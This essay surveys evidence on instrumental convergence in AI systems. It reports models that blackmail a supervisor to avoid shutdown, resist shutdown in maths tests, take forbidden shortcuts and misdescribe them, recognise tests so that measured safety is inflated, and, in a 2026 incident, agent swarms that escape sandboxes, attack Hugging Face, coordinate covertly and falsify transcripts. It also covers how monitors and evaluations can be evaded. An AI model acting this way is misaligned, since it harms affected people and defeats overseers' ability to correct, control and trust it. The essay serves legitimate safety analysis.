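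It could also build another machine without a counter. Jilk shows that rules about creating successors run into the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which successors would obey them. Requiring every successor to use the original filter might help, but would limit which successors the agent could build. He also points out that people would have to repeat a proof of good behaviour each time they changed the code. If the system learns, the proof would have to cover everything the system might ever experience.

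Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricting the design helps. They argue that a superintelligence useful enough to deal with epidemics or poverty must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, which puts it beyond existing methods of proof. This seems too quick, because a machine that can run any program could still have a provable limit, such as stopping after a million steps and printing only "yes" or "no". But a proof about what the machine prints doesn't cover what people do with the answer.

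They also admit that people manage without such proofs all the time. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people open apps every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle this.

### Which goal did it learn?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests can't reveal what goal a system has learned. In a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he claims to have proved that nobody can know whether a language model has misinterpreted its goals until after it misbehaves. He thinks safety testing can at best create the illusion that the problem is solved.

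His argument builds on an old puzzle about induction, or drawing general conclusions from past cases. Suppose an AI assistant has followed its owner's orders in every test so far. Its goal may be to follow them, or to follow them until 1 January 2040 and then make as many paperclips as possible, or to make the switch a day later, and so on. All these goals fit the test results equally well. More tests would rule out some of them but always leave infinitely many.

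The same could be said of anything people learn from experience. A bridge might obey the known laws of physics until 2040 and then fall down, and engineers don't worry about this. Even infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. Suppose we give a 0.05% chance to a change of behaviour in the first year after testing, 0.025% to one in the second, and keep halving. The total is

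0.05% + 0.025% + 0.0125% + … = 0.1%.

After a year of good behaviour, the total probability falls to about 0.05%. But somebody who started with a total of 50%, spread over the years in the same way, would still be at 33%. Arvan is therefore right that test results can't settle the matter alone. They have to be combined with a view about which goals training is likely to produce, and that view needs evidence too.

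It is plausible to start with a low probability that a network will switch its behaviour at a particular date, such as 2040. The network would have to contain a mechanism for the switch, and ordinary training gives us no reason to expect one. This argument doesn't apply to a treacherous turn, because there the system's behaviour can change without any change in its goal.

Developers also have a complete copy of the network, which gives them an advantage over someone assessing a bridge. The network is a fixed list of numbers that determines its response to each input, apart from any randomness the developers add. They can tell it that the year is 2040 and see what it does. But they can't try every input that might change its behaviour, and the one that matters may be a real chance to seize power, which is hard to fake.

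Researchers could instead study how a network's internal workings produce its outputs, which might reveal a bad motive that the system never shows in tests. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for making this study, called interpretability, a central aim of AI development, but acknowledges that the methods are hard to scale up, that their findings are uncertain, and that a network's internal concepts may not match human ones. Arvan thinks interpretability faces the same problem as testing, because researchers have to infer what an internal pattern means from a limited number of examples. A pattern that accompanied honest answers in every case they examined might mean something else in a new case.

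Even a correct reading of a system's internals might not be enough to predict its behaviour. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show irreducible behaviour, roughly meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting it. *The limited upside of interpretability* more cautiously suggests that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. For a superintelligence, that would mean running the experiment people were trying to avoid.

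The same essay presents coarse-grained models, which ignore most of the detail, as more promising. For example, we can predict that a kettle will boil without tracking individual water molecules. But like any theory of superintelligence, such a model would have to rely on evidence from weaker or confined systems.

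## Experiments on language models

Researchers can get evidence from weaker systems by testing language models. Many of these models now work as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks on a computer. If a model misbehaves in a simulated office, nobody gets hurt and the researchers can repeat the experiment. They can find out whether models pursue instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

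### Sixteen snapshots of one model

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) addresses the first question. Its hypothesis is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes the model more likely to pursue instrumental goals than training that mainly teaches it to give answers people like. The paper introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks for comparing models. The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including a model avoiding shutdown, running copies of itself and hiding unwanted actions, and another AI model grades the answers. In one case, a model told to make money unexpectedly set out to copy itself.

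Finished models differ in many ways besides their use of reinforcement learning, so a comparison between them can't show which difference mattered. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, got round this by giving the same 76 tasks to one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. Its developers had first trained it on example answers, then on people's or models' preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. These are some of the results:

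| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour (of 76) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After the example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After the preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 9 | 11.8% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning started, and the rate fell during most of reinforcement learning. Testing the model only at step 200 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the finished version.

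Between the first row and the last, 16 tasks changed category, 13 for the better and 3 for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would happen about 1% of the time. A larger version of the model also improved, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues checked whether alarming wording in some of the tasks could explain the pattern, but the tasks' framing accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

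The grading is a bigger problem. A second AI grader agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at step 200, where the rate peaked, which is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The graders agreed on 88% of the finished model's answers, though agreement is easier when nearly every answer is harmless. Responses also had a fairly short maximum length, so if the model reasoned at greater length late in training, it may sometimes have run out of space before it reached anything objectionable.

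InstrumentalEval scores what a model writes, and a model can describe how it would avoid shutdown without actually doing so. Alparslan and colleagues accept that such an answer doesn't show that the model has a matching goal.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Other researchers have let models take actions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, assigned 16 models to jobs at fictional companies and gave them access to email. In some versions, the company planned to replace the model. In others, the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Some versions combined both conditions.

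In the best-known case, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. In 96% of runs of one version of the scenario, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Some models in the study also leaked confidential information.

The emails gave the model a threat, a secret and a deadline, as the opening of a thriller might. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply have continued the story as expected. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) raises this problem for tests that resemble role-play in general, since a model may be playing a character instead of showing how it would behave at work. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model working as an office assistant would blackmail anyone. But it does show that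 a widely used model's training had not ruled out seriously harming a person in a scenario where doing so helped the model stay in operation.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes results like this to goal-directed behaviour combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. This is close to Omohundro's original argument, but an experiment that threatens both the model and its goal can't distinguish this explanation from a survival instinct.

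### A shutdown warning during a maths test

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research used a simpler set-up in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

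Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The models had been told to finish the problems, but not that shutdown mattered more. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that the instruction applied even if the problems remained unfinished, and to 2% when they said that it took priority over literally everything else.

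Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that unclear instructions explained much of the effect. When they told three leading models how to comply with the shutdown, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The second result particularly counts against the idea that the models were trying to survive, because an agent that wanted to survive should resist more when it learns that shutdown is permanent.

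Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He gives four reasons not to conclude that they would do so when the alternative is a catastrophe. The task involved nothing seriously harmful, the evidence came from one study of one task, clear instructions mostly limited the problem to one model out of 13, and the DeepMind researchers removed the effect by explaining more. The third reason offers only limited reassurance, since the paperclip scenario requires just one model.

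Even if the instruction was unclear, the result is still relevant to the paperclip maximiser story, which in its familiar version also begins with an unclear instruction. Researchers can clarify the instruction and measure whether the model then complies. A model that had misunderstood should comply, while a model with a goal of its own might carry on. Most of the 13 models would have passed this test.

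Another approach is to look for inconsistent decisions, as in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). A model might recommend replacing an outdated system with a better one, except when the model itself is the outdated system. If the wording were otherwise the same, it would be hard to attribute the inconsistency to the wording.

### Forbidden shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wanted to test models without melodramatic scenarios or unclear instructions. They gave ten models seven ordinary computing jobs, such as keeping a service running on too small a budget or finishing an analysis before the machine was due to shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's resources or interfering with the shutdown. Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.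 Software checked what the models had done, so the main result didn't depend on an AI grader.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The conditions reveal more than the average. Each covered 210 runs, and the published differences between them imply these counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
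| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but making the shortcut the only way to succeed raised the number of cases from 4 to 37. Models also hardly ever took a permitted shortcut that wouldn't help. The last two results suggest that the models took shortcuts partly because they were useful. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut, so the models weren't disobeying.

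When the official procedure couldn't cover a budget shortfall, one model took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished. In most of the cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could confirm from the records, the model had tried the official procedure first and had opened a document that set out the rules. Some models then misdescribed their actions, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

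Two of Google's Gemini models took the shortcut in 57 of their 336 runs, against 29 of 1,344 for the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. By the 3/*n* rule, that would rule out a rate above about 1.8%, but only for runs like these, and running the same job three times is less informative than running three different jobs. In a repeat of the blocked condition on the three worst jobs, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the rules or an official way to report that the job was stuck cut this to 4.

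These rates come from short jobs with no live users, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis concerns a wide range of final goals, and the seven jobs, which all amount to "finish this work", cover only a small part of it.

Clear rules had a similar effect on a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

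OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's typical failures were like those of an overconfident employee. For example, when asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a password-like key inside a running service and used it to read messages without clear permission.

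### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

A newer model may have lower rates only because it is better at recognising tests. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to identify which came from tests.

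*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can tell tests from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big companies scored higher than that company's older ones. They also found two faults in the usual method. A question that draws out one model's ability may work badly on another, so asking every model the same questions can understate the ability. And all the models tended to judge real conversations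 with Claude as more genuine than real conversations with other assistants. About 11% of the variation in their verdicts depended on which assistant had written the replies, so some of their apparent skill at recognising tests may come from recognising a writing style.

A deceptive system that recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise one, has only an 11% chance of getting through ten independent tests (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If it recognises 99%, its chance rises to 90%. This is mildly encouraging about current models, but a cautious system could do much better without getting better at recognising tests, by misbehaving only when it was almost certain that the opportunity was real. AUROC doesn't show how often a model could be that certain.

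Models can also recognise that they are being tested without being asked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, taking a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web, recognised which test it was and got hold of the answers. This mainly makes the test a less reliable measure of ability, but a model could also recognise a test of its conduct.

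### What models write about being tested

The easiest way to study unprompted recognition is to count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This rate can rise substantially during training. Li and colleagues report that it rose from 20% to 80% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a joint study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw it rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

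Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure for Astra rose to 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could.

The measured rate of evaluation awareness depends heavily on how realistic the test is. On coding tasks replayed from real work, Astra's reasoning showed it only 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%. In the original work, the rate was 0.76%. The difference between a 50% rate in one set of tests and a 10% rate in another may therefore be due more to the tests than to the models.

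All these counts are also likely too low. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, though nothing suggests they are less aware of being tested. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized".

### Does it change what they do?

Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

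If those rates were fixed, a model could appear to improve without changing at all. One that never recognised the test would have a blackmail rate of 55.1%. If it came to recognise the test half the time, the rate would fall to

0.5 × 55.1% + 0.5 × 6.5% = 30.8%.

The comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because a model already inclined to be cautious in a given run might also be more inclined to suspect a test. The OpenAI and Apollo study has better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed how aware the models were of being tested. Raising that awareness reduced covert misbehaviour, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Training the models not to act covertly greatly reduced such behaviour in tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

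Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse, because a model that decides nothing around it is real may do things it wouldn't do to real people. In the AISI exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. AISI says that if Astra attacked only targets it correctly took to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence about real situations. But models from other developers have wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated before they overstepped their limits.

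OpenAI tried to control for test awareness by looking only at replayed tasks in which neither Astra nor Sol gave any written sign of it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it harder to attribute Astra's lower rate to the test awareness it expresses, but the method can't exclude tasks where a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

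How much recognition could hide depends on how common it is. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 1% of all test runs. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise them is

1% / (1 − *a*).

That is 2% if it recognises half of the tests, 10% if it recognises nine in ten, and 100% if it recognises 99 in 100. So if a model recognised tests only when it said so, at a rate like Apollo's 50.6%, the tests could miss about half of the problem. If it recognised nearly all of them without saying so, they could miss almost all of it.

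In one simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo thinks Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra mentioned tests so often and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

The same doubt applies to the results of a test that OpenAI built after a security incident in July 2026. The test tempts a model to attack part of the testing equipment when its assigned problem is too hard. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI found a good deal of reasoning about grading and oversight in this test, although Astra's seemed to be mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero here doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

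### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to make it stop recognising tests. They compare the model's internal activity on material that looks like a test with its activity on material that doesn't, and find a pattern that distinguishes the two. They then weaken this pattern while the model takes a test. If its behaviour gets worse, the model was probably behaving well partly because it had recognised the test.

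Anthropic has done this with several models, and the results differ:

- The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding of a modest rise in some kinds of misbehaviour in that model.
- For Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour by more than in earlier models, according to the blog post *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026).
- Claude Mythos Preview became more willing to help people misuse it, but suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even then it misbehaved less than two older models did without suppression, according to an outside summary called *Evaluation Awareness*.

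The last result is reassuring for the paperclip case, where power-seeking and self-preservation matter most, but only to the extent that the intervention worked. Weakening one pattern may leave the model with other ways to recognise a test. It may also disturb something else, such as the model's general caution, which could make its behaviour worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six models whose internals anyone can examine. It distinguishes between what a model represents internally, what it says and what affects its behaviour, and argues that no single number captures all three. Researchers also disagree about how much evaluation awareness affects behaviour. One paper from 2026 is titled *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, and another is titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*.

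In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had the best results so far on its behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits or do things that are hard to undo. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its testing. The model's *System Card* (2026) repeats Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

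Meanwhile, awareness was rising. For recent models, Anthropic has had an AI investigator examine the internal activity behind each audit transcript, and an AI judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. In November 2026, cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the shares of transcripts that reached this level:

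| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that for Mythos 5.2 Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair complaint. If awareness affected choices in 43% of transcripts but only made the model more polite, the audit would still be useful. If it stopped the model from doing something dangerous, the audit would be badly misleading, and the percentage alone can't distinguish these cases.

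### Measuring parts of a paperclip maximiser

None of these models is known to have a single unlimited goal, and none could have killed anyone in these tests. Most of their tasks were finite. Once a model had solved the last maths problem, staying switched on would not have helped with the task, whereas a paperclip maximiser always benefits from another hour of operation. A researcher could tell a model to make as many paperclips as possible, but that would test how it responds to an instruction. It is much harder to find out whether training has given the model a final goal of its own, and what that goal is.

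Researchers can still measure some of the parts separately. They can compare useful shortcuts with useless ones, test whether a clear prohibition stops the behaviour, track it through training, and estimate how often the model recognises a test. Even a weak model would be alarming if it kept taking forbidden shortcuts after every clarification, in many unrelated jobs, and only when they were useful. That would be much better evidence of a persistent goal than the blackmail scenario provides, and developers could find it without building a more powerful model.

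Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. The simplest explanation for Grok 4's eventual compliance is that it had misjudged which of its instructions mattered most until somebody corrected it. But a paperclip maximiser still too weak to defeat its owners would also obey once it understood what they were checking.

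## OpenAI's tests and safety cases in 2026

The experiments on language models were run in settings where they could not hurt anyone. OpenAI meant its cybersecurity tests to be equally harmless, but in July 2026 the AI agents taking one of these tests broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following months, OpenAI rebuilt its test environments, held back a model that had done badly in its tests, and began writing structured arguments that its training was safe.

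### The test that got out

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. It relied on sandboxes, closed-off computing environments, to keep the agents away from the internet.

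The agents got onto the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find signs that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

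A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

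Many of these agents had exercises that couldn't be completed because the specified weakness didn't give access. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags anyway. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and disqualify them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs and passed.

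OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's version explains more, since it accounts for agents that carried on after they had the flags. It also draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. However, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, and the two organisations didn't examine exactly the same runs and dates.

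On either account the agents were trying to pass a test, and they gained access, passwords and allies because these would help. This is closer to the instrumental convergence thesis than the blackmail scenario was, because nobody had written a plot for the agents to follow. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But all of them had much the same goal and the same developer, so the incident provides little evidence about agents with very different goals. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

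The impossible exercises seem to have mattered a great deal. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. In earlier experiments, models showed a milder version of this pattern, taking forbidden shortcuts much more often when the official procedure was blocked.

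### Why the test was more dangerous than the product

To find out how much harm a system could do, testers have to let it try. If they leave the safeguards on, they measure the safeguards as well as the system. Removing them means running something more dangerous than anything they would sell, with safety depending entirely on containment. If a restriction fails, the experiment becomes a full-power run. That problem seemed rather abstract for a superintelligence, but it came up here with models that nobody considers superintelligent.

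OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing safeguards. With the instructions and software it gives its customers, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. That may not be enough when a developer runs so many agents. The same reduction in July would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to about seven, but those seven might still have succeeded, because a single agent found the first working Hugging Face passwords and posted them for the rest.

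METR also found clear signs in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, that an agent had made the record show a different action or result from the real one. Testers can't rely on a transcript unless they know that the system under test can't rewrite it. The examples were small trials, and in every case METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But METR couldn't rule out more sophisticated falsification that it had missed.

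### Warnings in May and June

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that people would learn from small failures before they faced a fatal one. OpenAI did encounter small failures first.

On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't open some files it needed tried to break through to the internet. Four days later another left a note on a shared service asking whether anyone had a missing file, and other agents began to find such notes and reply. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. It closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but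 agents got out again on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the message board or its importance, and admits that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. There were further warnings in the agents' training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, handed in the copy and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Nobody had chosen this tendency or looked for it until after the attack, when OpenAI reviewed the records and found that such cheating and probing had increased during training.

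This gives some support to each side of the argument about critical tries. The dangerous behaviour appeared early, in mild forms, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the people who saw parts of it didn't put them together in two months, and a small failure is useful only if somebody recognises it as a smaller version of the large one.

In response to the attack, OpenAI isolated its research systems more thoroughly and extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, which had mostly covered employees' coding work. It says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to recognise an attack after studying it for a month.

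On 20 September a model in training used a different gap, in the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This makes stopping a model much faster, but a person or monitor still has to notice the problem before anyone can give the order. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they reached the internet.

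One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not run the research model that had caused most of the damage.

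### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had dropped the plan. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

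This is a clear example of people finding misalignment before release and acting on it. The tests could evidently detect at least some deception. Because the model behaved badly, it is also hard to dismiss the result with the usual objection that a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

Jain gave no scores in the remarks that thezvi quotes, so it's hard to judge how much worse the model was or how bad a result has to be before OpenAI stops a release. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even before employees used it. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed that evaluation or passed it and failed a later one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that lies about its work and oversteps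 its instructions is a poor product as well as a safety problem, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a safety problem that customers didn't mind.

OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base model. That is reasonable if it uses the failed tests to find out what went wrong. The danger is that repeated attempts may eventually produce a model that passes without being any better. Suppose, as the worst case, that every model trained from this base is misaligned, and that the tests catch nine in ten of them. The chance that at least one of ten candidates gets through is

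1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A test that works well once can therefore work badly as a filter that a developer uses repeatedly. Changing the tests between attempts would help, as would finding what in training caused a failure instead of just trying again.

Some faults may not show up in any test before a model is deployed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the same day that the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, describes a model trained for very long tasks. When a limited group of employees used this model, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company takes this as an argument for releasing models in stages, which is a good argument as long as the first users can survive the failures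 that the tests missed.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case sets out the argument from test results to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use, so that other people can challenge it. The argument is needed because the results alone don't establish that conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to deploying the system in a given context.

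The main claim of a safety case for a lift might be that passengers won't fall. The argument would be that the cables can hold several times the weight of a full car, and that a brake will grip the rails if the cables break. Load tests and inspections would supply the evidence. A critic could ask whether anybody had tested the brake in the cold.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the same for the most advanced AI systems, saying that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training, or to deploy. OpenAI also turned to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), after an accident that happened before any release. The company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational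 north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed. Aviation's standard is itself a modest target, because its methods have trouble with very low failure rates in software.

OpenAI's guidelines, published with this statement, are fairly practical. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that developers should check training exercises for faults, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and stop further work if the rate passes a set threshold. Automatic graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. The agents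 in July wrote frankly about cheating, and METR found them uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so it would be a pity if training removed this frankness.

Several people would have to approve a training run, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and others would have to argue against it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

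### Unable, prevented or trustworthy

A developer who claims that an AI won't cause a catastrophe can argue that it can't, that something will prevent it, or that it wouldn't even if it could. Most real safety cases would probably combine these arguments.

The claim that a system cannot cause a catastrophe depends most on tests. The developer gives the system difficult exercises with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym, and shows that it fails at something a catastrophe would require. The developer needs theory to say what a catastrophe would require. For example, a model's inability to design a dangerous virus is reassuring only about plans that need such a virus.

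The tests must also bring out everything the system can do. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to go beyond the limits set for them the longer they worked, so a short test could miss this behaviour. METR found that the agents reached some goals together that similar agents probably could not have reached alone, so testing them one at a time would have underestimated what the group could do.

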